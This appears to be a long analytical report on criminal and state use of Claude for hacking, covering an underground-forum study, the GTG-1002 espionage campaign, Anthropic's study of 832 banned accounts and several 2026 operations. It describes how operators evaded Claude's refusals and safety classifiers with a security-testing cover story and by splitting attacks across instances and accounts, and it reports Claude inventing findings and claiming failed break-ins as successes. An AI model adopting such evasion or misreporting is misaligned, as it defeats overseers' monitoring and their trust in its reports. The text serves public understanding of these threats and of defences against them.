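Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, collected 97,895 AI-related discussions started on underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. People who could already program saved time, mainly on routine code that any software business might need. AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams, all of which criminals had already heavily automated.

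Hughes and colleagues also found that safeguards were hindering forum users, who by late 2024 were complaining that jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, were hard to find and often stopped working within days. The researchers returned to the forums in July 2026 and found that many more people had been using Claude since January, but still mostly for generic programming, and that newcomers were still struggling.

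Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a profitable method has good reason not to post about it, and they left out state hackers and serious organised crime. Their study could easily miss a lone extortionist like GTG-2002. They argue, however, that if AI were turning large numbers of beginners into capable hackers, some would boast about it or sell lessons, and the forums contain very little of either. This is good evidence against a general wave of newly skilled criminals in those communities, though it cannot rule out individual cases like the ransomware seller.

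By September 2026, Anthropic was assessing uplift (how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it) by speed, scale and depth. Those measures suit GTG-2002 better than the argument about skill, because the case is notable for one person attacking 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic did not estimate how many the same person could have attacked without Claude.

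## Autumn 2025: the espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

In mid-September 2025, about three weeks after publishing the extortion case, Anthropic detected a bigger operation that also used Claude Code. A group it labelled GTG-1002 was trying to break into large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets and confirmed a handful of break-ins, from which SC Media estimated a success rate of about 10 to 17%. The group was trying to steal secrets rather than collect ransoms, and Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

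The summer's extortionist had steered Claude with a file of instructions. GTG-1002 built software to do most of the steering.

### Six phases

The group's framework, built around Claude Code, split each attack into small technical jobs for separate instances of Claude. It recorded what they found and used the results to set the next job. The instances could operate other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. Most of the tools were free ones that security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers.

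Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

1. The operators entered a target and persuaded Claude to take part. The framework then set Claude to work on several targets at once.
2. Claude surveyed each target's systems, listed the services running on them and picked out the valuable ones, such as databases.
3. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether an attack would work. It then reported back, and an operator decided whether to go ahead.
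4. Inside a network, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems to see what each one opened. The operators reviewed the collection and approved access to the most sensitive systems.
5. Claude searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. The operators made the final choice of what to take.
6. Claude kept written records throughout, so that another operator could take over or resume an interrupted campaign. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

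Anthropic published timings for two typical sequences. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing the attack, breaking in and looking around, while a human spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours emptying a database, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the results, while the human part took five to twenty minutes.

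One operator could therefore supervise several attacks at once. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. His testimony is in the transcript of the 17 December 2025 hearing, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

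Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. Anthropic first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at its peak. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still faster than a person could type them.

### Invented results

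Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. According to Graham, it also claimed to have succeeded when it had failed. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time that automation had saved them. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

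Anthropic gave no error rate, so it is hard to tell how far these fabrications explain the 25 or so failures. SC Media pointed out that the low success rate could also mean the targets had good defences.

False claims of success make an investigator's job harder too. If Claude writes in a log that it has entered a database, that doesn't prove it did. Anthropic says it validated the handful of successful break-ins but does not explain how. The best check would be to ask the organisations, some of which Anthropic had notified.

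### How the group avoided the safeguards

The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, much the same cover story GTG-2002 had used. The framework made the story easier to believe by giving each instance of Claude only a fragment of the attack. Each fragment looked like routine security work, and no instance could see what the others were doing.

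Graham told Congress that the group had also spread the fragments across many accounts and routed its traffic through its own network, which disguised the traffic's origin. Spreading the fragments would have weakened both flag counts and account summaries, because each account held only part of the attack.

Anthropic's report attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack". Anthropic runs classifiers for hacking alongside YARA rules, a standard security tool that searches for set patterns in files or text. Graham told Congress that one of these systems raised an alarm and human investigators took over, but he did not say which system.

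Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. Seth Magaziner, a congressman from Rhode Island, asked why detection had taken so long. He suggested that Anthropic flag anyone who asks for help finding security weaknesses, but that rule would mostly flag honest testers.

Two weeks is a big improvement on the nine months that another actor spent using Claude against Vietnamese targets. But by Anthropic's own timings, the two sequences together take three to ten hours of machine time, so a group working at that pace could still have a victim's data long before being detected.

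### The ten-day investigation

Each ban during the ten-day investigation risked alerting the group, but leaving the accounts open until Anthropic had mapped the whole campaign would have let the break-ins continue. Anthropic also notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and shared indicators with partners, including other leading AI companies.

Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began work on a system for spotting autonomous attacks early and on techniques for investigating operations spread over many accounts. These two defences address the weaknesses that GTG-1002 had exploited. A month after the report, Graham still described the early-warning system as a prototype, and Anthropic has not published figures showing how much better the new classifiers are.

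### The missing indicators

Many security researchers immediately disliked the report. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise when they expose a hacking group, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and detectable with existing products (CyberScoop, *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

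In a post quoted by The Stack, a hacking specialist who writes as djnn objected that very little of Anthropic's account could be verified. Djnn listed what a normal report would contain, such as domain names, file fingerprints, the names of the tools and a mapping to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it has agreements. This helps those organisations, but others benefit only if their security supplier is among them. Independent researchers without access cannot use the indicators to test Anthropic's conclusions.

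If Beaumont is right about the techniques, indicators for the tools would have added little. The network addresses would have been more useful, because other investigators could have used them to find further victims and to compare the group's infrastructure with that of known hackers.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for different details: prompts, code samples, failures and how often humans had to step in. Prompts and code might also help people copy the attack, but publishing an error rate or the number of human interventions seems less dangerous.

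MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, listing about two dozen techniques. This fills one of the gaps djnn complained about, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account and cites the same source for each technique. The entry makes the campaign easier to compare with others, but it doesn't confirm that the campaign happened as described.

Anthropic has also become somewhat more open. Its September 2026 report includes a section of indicators for GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, but covers only operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards.

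### How much of the work Claude did

Several academics doubted the figure of 80 to 90%. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation a hybrid in which humans supervised the critical decisions. She thought existing software and scripts could have saved a similar amount of work. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the story was plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them.

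Anthropic's Klein has qualified the claim, telling CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic and that people had done the hardest part, which was building the framework. The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) is also cautious, describing the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

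A more basic problem is that Anthropic has never made clear what the percentage measures. The report refers to tactical work in one place and total effort in another, while Graham told Congress that Claude had automated 80 to 90% of the tasks. The figure does not seem to be a share of time, because humans account for only about 3 to 5% of the combined hours in Anthropic's two timed examples, compared with the 10 to 20% that Anthropic assigns to them. This estimate assumes that the low ends of the time ranges go together, as do the high ends. If the figure is a share of tasks, testing one password may count as much as approving a break-in.

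The figure also appears to exclude the work of building the framework, and it cannot fully account for what the operators did outside Claude, such as discussing targets.

Anthropic's evidence supports a looser claim, that Claude carried out most of the steps between one human approval and the next. Even the sceptics quoted by Live Science found this worrying, because it lets a few people attack many more targets. The estimate of a ten-person team is less well supported. Easterly noted that nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks AI accelerated and which ones standard tools could have handled, so the estimate may assume an unusually slow team.

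### Whether it was the first

Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The hacking methods were not new, as Graham acknowledged to Congress. GTG-1002 was also not the first suspected Chinese group to use a language model. The Stack pointed to an 8 October 2025 report in which the security company Volexity concluded that a group it tracks as UTA0388 was using them. Volexity based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions. OpenAI had also described attackers using its models to write simple malware components.

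As The Stack describes these cases, the models helped hackers but did not carry out break-ins across many networks. Anthropic's narrower claim therefore still holds, and the closest comparable case is its own extortion case from the summer. By September 2026, however, Anthropic was reporting that every class of actor it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working.

### Why Anthropic blamed China

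The report did not explain how Anthropic had identified the hackers, according to a New York Times story in The Star, *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to accusations made without evidence.

Klein and Graham later gave some reasons. Klein said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets matched the likely interests of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Graham cited technical evidence from the network that had disguised the group's traffic. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, roughly nine to six with a lunch break, and took weekends and Chinese holidays off.

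The working hours are weak evidence, since Singapore and Perth share Beijing's time zone and anyone can fake a schedule. The holidays narrow the possibilities a little. The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it, and Klein said there was more he could not disclose. SC Media noted soon after the report that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the attribution.

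Some observers wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why the hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in the AI race. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a state group that wanted secrecy would have used its own model. She suggested that the hackers may have wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington.

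Graham told Congress that the attackers used Claude because American models were the best available. This fits the evidence better than Saade's theory that they wanted to be caught, since they hid behind a private network and spread their work over many accounts.

### One company's word

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Anthropic's motives. He told Senator Chris Murphy that the senator was being manipulated by people seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies that lobby for them. The Stack reported that LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun had his own interest in the matter, since Meta had released models for anyone to download.

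Anthropic took the case to Congress, mostly to argue for keeping advanced computer chips out of China. Its written statements there did not ask for limits on American open models. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, used the campaign to argue that the national security stakes were no longer speculative. He called access to chips and chip-making tools the most important controllable factor in the AI race. Graham argued that Anthropic could catch the hackers only because they had to use an American model. If China could train equally good models, he warned, "We simply won't see the attacks coming."

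The argument is reasonable, but it made a serious Chinese attack politically useful to Anthropic. The company also had a commercial interest in publicizing the attack. An account in which Claude does the work of ten hackers and Anthropic catches the attackers advertises both the model and the company's safeguards. Anthropic supplies models to many large cybersecurity companies, and it recommended in its report that defenders experiment with AI. By the time of its September 2026 report, it was also planning a stock market listing, as the American radio station WDBO noted.

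Some of Anthropic's disclosures went against its own interests. It had to admit that spies had used its product to enter government agencies and that its safeguards had taken up to two weeks to detect them. It also disclosed that Claude had invented results. There is good reason to believe these admissions, because a company making up a story to impress customers would probably have left them out.

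Anthropic was an interested party, but its account would be hard to check even if it had been entirely honest. It held the conversations that showed what Claude had done, and its staff decided what counted as a break-in, how to measure Claude's share of the work and whom to blame. In an ordinary hacking case, the victim, its security firm and a government agency may each hold part of the evidence, so they can correct one another's mistakes. Here, an honest mistake by Anthropic could go unnoticed because nobody else is publicly known to have the evidence needed to find it.

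Later sources have added less evidence than their number suggests. Graham had a strong reason to tell the truth under oath, but he was describing his own company's investigation. MITRE catalogued Anthropic's account, and most journalists and politicians also started from it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

An account with one source can also gain details as people repeat it. At the hearing, Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may well be American, but Anthropic has not named any of them, so the public cannot tell how much of the campaign targeted the United States.

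Some of Anthropic's claims are easier to check than others. Anthropic told victims, authorities and other AI companies about the campaign, and any of them could have objected if no attack had taken place. Few if any of them could check how much of the work Claude did, because the evidence is in conversations that Anthropic holds. Partners with the indicators can test part of the attribution to China, but the public has to take Anthropic's word for it.

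For GTG-20006, the Russian group, Anthropic could cite a report Microsoft had published in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi. A similar report on GTG-1002, from a victim or a security company that had watched the same network, would help far more than another retelling because outsiders could compare what the hackers did with what Claude's logs recorded.

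## One year of banned accounts, measured

Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to what most hackers do with Claude. On 3 June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published a broader study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They wanted to know what the users had asked Claude to do and which users posed the greatest risk.

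### How the accounts became data

Automated safeguards found some of the accounts, and the Threat Intelligence team found others. Anthropic also banned other hackers during the year, but Guru and colleagues included only the accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to classify. They do not say how many were banned in total.

For each account, they summarized the activity, identified the attack methods and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, the MITRE catalogue. Under each tactic, or goal, the catalogue lists techniques for reaching it, such as phishing to gain entry. Many techniques also have variants with their own entries.

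The accounts produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques (counting variants) and all 14 tactics. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago such a range might have been a sign of a well-funded, mature operation. That comparison is weak, because asking Claude for help with a technique is easier than using it in a real attack. The way accounts were selected probably also raises the median, since an account that Anthropic banned after one or two requests would rarely have left enough detail to be included.

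Guru and colleagues also use "account" and "actor" interchangeably, although one person can hold many accounts. If several of the 832 accounts belonged to the same group, they may have counted that group more than once.

### Mostly preparation

Most of the accounts used Claude to get ready for an attack. The shares that used it for some of the main techniques were:

- Writing malware: 67.3%
- Disguising files or code so that security software misses them: 64.7%
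- Collecting data from a computer: 55.9%
- Disabling or weakening security tools: 54.9%
- Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate running program: 30.3%
- Lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a breached network: 6.5%

Moving laterally through a network, stealing data, gaining higher privileges and doing damage together made up only 8.7% of the observations. But someone who had Claude write malware may have moved through the victim's network without Claude's help.

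The techniques were mostly familiar. Verizon used the first 11 months of the data in its annual data breach report, and according to TechTarget, fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques.

### A score that adds instead of multiplying

To compare the accounts, Guru and colleagues invented the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which runs from 0 to 100. It has three components:

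- **Threat (0 to 35 points)** covers how clear the actor's intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence shows about them and how they try to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the actor's prompts and use of tools.
- **Vulnerability (0 to 35 points)** covers how far the model can help with the harm requested, and how risky the route to it is. The API and Claude Code earn the most points because they allow automation.
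- **Impact (0 to 30 points)** covers actual or potential consequences, using scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers and the judgement of its investigators.

Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them should fail, but ARiES adds them. The table compares the two methods for three accounts with invented scores. For the multiplied version, each component is divided by its maximum, and the product is scaled to 100.

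| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who makes a dangerous exploit by accident | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Malware author with no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Minor hacker, 40% of the maximum on everything | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6.4 |

Multiplication ranks the minor hacker first and gives the other two the same score as a harmless user, while addition ranks both above the minor hacker. The first two accounts follow scenarios that Guru and colleagues use to defend their choice. They argue that Anthropic would want to know about a beginner who has stumbled on a working exploit, and to catch the malware author before there is a victim.

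An ARiES score helps decide which accounts deserve attention first, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Because the score adds its components together, a skilled attacker with obvious intent could get up to 35 points even if Claude refused every request, so a high score doesn't measure uplift.

### Which accounts scored highest

The mean score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and this technique was the strongest marker of high risk. Stealing stored passwords and planting web shells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server, were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. Logging in to other machines remotely was more common by a similar factor, though fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for it. Disguising malware was about equally common among the highest-risk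 and lowest-risk accounts.

Some of this association follows from how the score works. Investigators award points for actual or potential consequences, and an intruder moving through a live network is already close to causing some. The association would be more informative if Guru and colleagues had compared lateral movement with something outside the score, such as the number of confirmed victims.

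Skill was a weak predictor of the score. Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade from the score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and what remained. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these correlations shows that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation and the number of techniques for about 7%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

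The weak correlation between skill and danger may mean, as Anthropic concludes, that AI now carries out difficult work for people who could not do it themselves, but it has other possible causes. An unskilled user probably had to do something fairly alarming to leave a detailed record, while a skilled one could attract attention through expertise alone. This selection would make skill and danger look less related than they are among all attackers. Errors in Claude's grading would also weaken the correlation, and they are likely because an expert who leaves the technical work to Claude may type very simple requests.

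How actors accessed Claude made no detectable difference to their ARiES scores, even though ARiES gives extra points for using the API and Claude Code. Those points may be few, or actors who used only the chat app may have made up for them elsewhere. About 80% of the actors used Claude Code, so the other groups may also have been too small to reveal a difference.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the change in the attacker population the study's most consequential finding. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the firm tells its clients that low-skilled attackers can now work at the level of far more capable ones. The study has no comparison group of attackers working without AI, so it can't show how much Claude raised anyone's level.

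### The rise in the second half of the year

ARiES sorts accounts into low, medium, high and critical risk. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers are moving towards more dangerous work without having to become more skilled.

The work changed much less than the scores. The median stayed at 16 techniques, the most common techniques were largely the same, and preparation still dominated. Looking for user accounts inside a system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while building tools such as malware fell by 12% and phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues do not explain whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If they are relative, an 8.9% increase in an uncommon technique could come from a handful of accounts.

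A small increase in scores can move many accounts into a higher category if they were already close to the line. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a figure invented for this example because the study doesn't report the real one. Adding about 6 points to every score would raise the share above the line from 33.5% to 56.1%.

Either more dangerous behaviour or more capable models could explain those points. Part of the vulnerability component depends on what the model can do, so the same request might score higher when made to a newer Claude. In that case, the risk would have increased even though the attackers had not changed.

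Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. The timing makes this a serious possibility, because the second half of the study began around September 2025, when Anthropic was strengthening its hacking classifiers after the extortion case. It improved them again after the espionage case. These changes would have helped Anthropic find people working inside victims' networks, who tend to score highly, even if there were no more of them than before.

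Anthropic could test this by measuring the rise only among accounts found through methods that stayed the same all year, or by using the newer tools to search whatever older records it still has. Without such a test, the figures show that the accounts Anthropic caught and could describe became riskier by its own measure, but they are weaker evidence about attackers in general. They also can't support the study's claim that more people are using AI for hacking, because that would require the totals that Guru and colleagues left out.

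The study probably also understates what the most capable attackers do, because, as Mishcon de Reya points out, they may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using other companies' models or open ones. Other attackers divide their work between models. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes one who used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at the security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from that operation. Records like these could provide an outside check on Anthropic's scores, but the study's data are anonymous, so the public cannot tell whether that attacker's accounts are among the 832.

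### Why GTG-1002 scored 100

The Chinese espionage group from autumn 2025 received the maximum score, although it used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk actors had a similar profile, and several low-risk actors used more techniques.

Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffolding that let Claude link the stages of an attack. In one victim's cloud systems, Claude collected access keys, used them to reach more systems and adjusted its approach when it met unexpected software. It then compressed tens of thousands of internal records for removal, and a human directed the final download.

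This explanation is only partly convincing, because ARiES has no separate component for autonomy. The closest, vulnerability, is worth at most 35 points. GTG-1002 must have received the other 65 for threat and impact, and it was a skilled group with clear intent that had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets. A group that did the same damage while using Claude only as an adviser might also have scored close to 100. The case does show that counting an attacker's techniques can badly underrate the attacker, but the same would have been true of a skilled group that used no AI.

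### What the catalogue leaves out

ATT&CK records what an attacker did, such as logging in to a second machine with a stolen password, but it has no standard way to record who or what decided to do it. Two intruders who took the same ten steps would have identical lists of techniques, even if one typed every command over a fortnight and the other had Claude choose and carry out the steps in an afternoon, against several victims at once.

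Guru and colleagues identify three behaviours that had no entry of their own in the catalogue: running a whole chain of attack stages autonomously, deciding during an attack where to go next, and acting on an AI's directions with no human involved. They also report that all 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue. This is limited evidence that the catalogue is complete, because a search for its techniques won't find behaviour it omits.

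MITRE has been adding entries about AI since before the study came out. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) covers attackers who use language models to research their targets. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) covers producing text, images and other material for an operation, and cites the records that Claude kept for GTG-1002 as an example. Both entries date from March 2026, and neither distinguishes an attacker who asks a model for help from one who lets it run the attack.

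The catalogue has also changed, so anyone who repeats the study with the current version will have to convert the old figures before comparing results. Defence evasion was the study's largest category, and 84.4% of the actors used Claude for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record that version 19 split this tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, bringing the number of tactics to 15.

Version 20 followed on 13 October, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month list more AI techniques among the main changes. According to Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, the additions include direct and indirect prompt injection, which means feeding an AI system instructions that make it do something its owner did not intend. These entries help defenders whose own AI systems are attacked, which is a different problem from attackers using Claude.

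MITRE's prose summary of the GTG-1002 campaign describes how the operators automated the work, but analysts can't search for this across campaigns as easily as for a numbered technique. Guru and colleagues want new categories for autonomous behaviour that cut across the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing the idea with MITRE.

Victims would find such categories hard to use. A company's logs may show that someone entered with a stolen password and moved unusually fast, but ordinary automated scripts are fast too. The best evidence of who made the decisions is usually in the conversation with the model, so AI companies would have to supply much of the information.

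### Changes to detection

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic updated its classifiers to catch the techniques most closely associated with high scores. It also expanded its probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. When the study came out, Anthropic was still developing ways to detect autonomous attacks from patterns such as long sequences of steps without human input, or a model choosing its own route through a network.

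Anthropic had also introduced safeguards on its most capable models that immediately block some requests, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. It says the findings helped shape these safeguards. Professionals go through a verification programme for security work that could serve either attack or defence.

The study covers only accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so it can't show how many more attackers these changes catch or how many honest users they stop. It shows which techniques go with higher scores among attackers, but not how often legitimate security testers ask for the same things. Lateral movement, for example, is a normal part of many authorised tests. It is also too rare to serve as the main warning sign, since a perfect detector for it would have found 54 of the 832 accounts.

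## Hacking operations, December 2025 to August 2026

Few of the 832 banned accounts had used Claude to move through a victim's network, but this was routine in the main hacking cases of Anthropic's September 2026 report. Four of those cases involve a Russian espionage group, a set of data thieves, a Chinese group that searched for unknown software flaws, and a hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for a political cause). These actors used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which have stricter safeguards.

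Anthropic concludes from these cases that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it, and that how autonomously an AI works is separate from how much harm it does. It named no victims and did not explain how it found any of the four operations, so the few outside sources are important.

### A Russian group that automated its repairs

GTG-20006 spied on governments, armed forces and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic identified one operator as a Russian speaker whose methods and targets were typical of Russian state espionage. It said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

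Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations across the group's plans, reconnaissance and live attacks. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the campaign "hit" more than 20, a stronger claim than Anthropic's, since some may have appeared only in the plans. Anthropic's count is also confusing, because Anthropic reports that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

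Anthropic reports that the group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and copied mailboxes at at least two makers of drone parts. The group also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its components. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

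People chose the targets and otherwise spent most of their time adjusting the instruction files that drove the automated work. AI agents researched the targets, set up phishing sites, ran commands inside victims' networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic mostly writes "AI" rather than "Claude" when describing this work, so it is unclear whether the group also used other companies' models.

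The agents also maintained the group's malware. They checked whether security products detected it, and when one did, they altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The new version then went into use.

This matters because much of computer defence works by imposing costs. A security company that discovers a malicious program can publish a signature, a description by which its products recognise that program everywhere. The attacker then has to pay programmers to write something new, and can do little until they finish. In an invented example, a spying program works for ten days before security products recognise it:

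- If programmers need ten days to replace it, the attacker has a working program 50% of the time.
- If agents need two hours, the attacker has one 99% of the time.
- If the defenders become much faster and recognise each version after one day, the attacker's share falls to 9% with the programmers, but only to 92% with the agents.

Writing signatures faster therefore hardly helps defenders against agents, though it helps a great deal against human programmers. Anthropic concludes that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted the burden back onto defenders. It has not published how often the agents rebuilt the malware or how long a rebuild took.

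Signatures are also only one kind of defence. A rebuilt program still has to collect passwords and send them somewhere, and security products can watch for that behaviour. Attackers try to hide behaviour too, but they have less freedom to change it. Other measures, such as switching off a sign-in method that the attackers abuse, don't depend on recognising malware.

### Evidence from the hotel networks

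According to Anthropic, GTG-20006 compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, redirected guests' traffic to its own servers and tried to install malware on their devices. It then combined hotel records with data from the devices to choose further targets, and was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine.

The attacks on hotel Wi-Fi are the best-corroborated part of the four cases. On 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic's report, the security company ReliaQuest described attackers who had taken over Wi-Fi gateways at hotels and conference centres and were sending guests to fake Microsoft login pages. *Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials* (Paganini, 2026) summarised its findings. Microsoft published *CaptiveCrunch* on 31 July. It had watched the attacks since early May, found compromised networks in several countries,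 and attributed the attacks to a part of Midnight Blizzard that it tracks as Storm-2945. It said that AI supported a significant portion of the operations.

Microsoft had not yet established how the hackers got into the Wi-Fi systems, but it noticed that the affected networks had equipment and management systems in common, and suspected that the hackers had access to a shared service. Anthropic reported break-ins at the companies that run the Wi-Fi, which would explain such access.

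Microsoft also observed the hackers rapidly changing their main spying program. A second program contained detailed comments, some explaining how the code avoided particular Microsoft detections. Microsoft thought the style suggested that AI might have helped write them. These findings support Anthropic's description of malware under constant revision, but they don't show that agents made the revisions without a person.

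Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts are not fully independent, however. Microsoft thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, and its report does not mention GTG-20006. Anthropic tied the group to Midnight Blizzard by pointing to public reporting. If that reporting was Microsoft's, the two companies' agreement about who was responsible may rest on a single attribution. ReliaQuest's earlier report is better evidence that the hotel attacks took place, but the evidence for Claude's role in them comes from Anthropic.

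ReliaQuest thought the attackers wanted the accounts of corporate travellers, whereas Anthropic emphasised Ukrainian officials and drone makers as targets. Both may be right, because ReliaQuest protects businesses and so would mostly see attacks on business travellers.

Anthropic says it disrupted the group's activity, shared intelligence and strengthened its safeguards, but it doesn't say when. Microsoft traced the group's AI-assisted phishing back to February 2026 and described the intrusions as ongoing on 31 July. If Anthropic banned the accounts before the end of July, the campaign continued after the bans. If it banned them later, the group may have been able to use Claude for up to half a year.

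### Data theft within hours

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals who stole companies' data and demanded money to keep it private. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts followed by extortion. The clusters had their own tools and ways of working, and Anthropic connected them through their similar approaches and aims. Those similarities are fairly weak evidence of a single organisation, since many extortionists steal customer records and threaten to publish them.

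Most of the break-ins began with a stolen or exposed password or key. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for access keys that developers had left inside. The operators then gave Claude a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to examine the network, write programs and keep trying. Anthropic found that the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. The operators themselves decided whom to extort and what to do with the data.

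At one company, the attackers started with a single stolen developer token (data that proves a user's identity to a computer system) and had full control of the company's cloud systems in about three hours. At a business software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

Some victims supplied online software to other businesses, which made the damage much wider. The attackers reached data belonging to about 200 customers of one such provider. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. A break-in at another software provider exposed data from thousands of customer organisations.

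These totals partly reflect how much data the providers held. Once attackers control a provider's database, copying 2,000 tokens takes little more effort than copying 20, with or without AI. Claude probably contributed more before and after the copying, by working out how unfamiliar systems operated and building tools to collect data from many customers at once. Anthropic does not estimate how long a skilled team would have needed for the same breaches.

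In one of the worst cases, the criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic does not say how many they took. The criminals also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes, and one said they had collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had robbed and extorted.

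Anthropic banned the accounts it had detected, added measures to catch the same actors if they returned, and worked with authorities, companies and victims to limit the damage. The safeguards had not been quick enough to prevent that damage. One attacker used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks and attacked other organisations with it.

### The Changsha group's search for new flaws

GTG-10007's operators, Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, Hunan, used Claude to look for zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Anthropic is the only source for this case.

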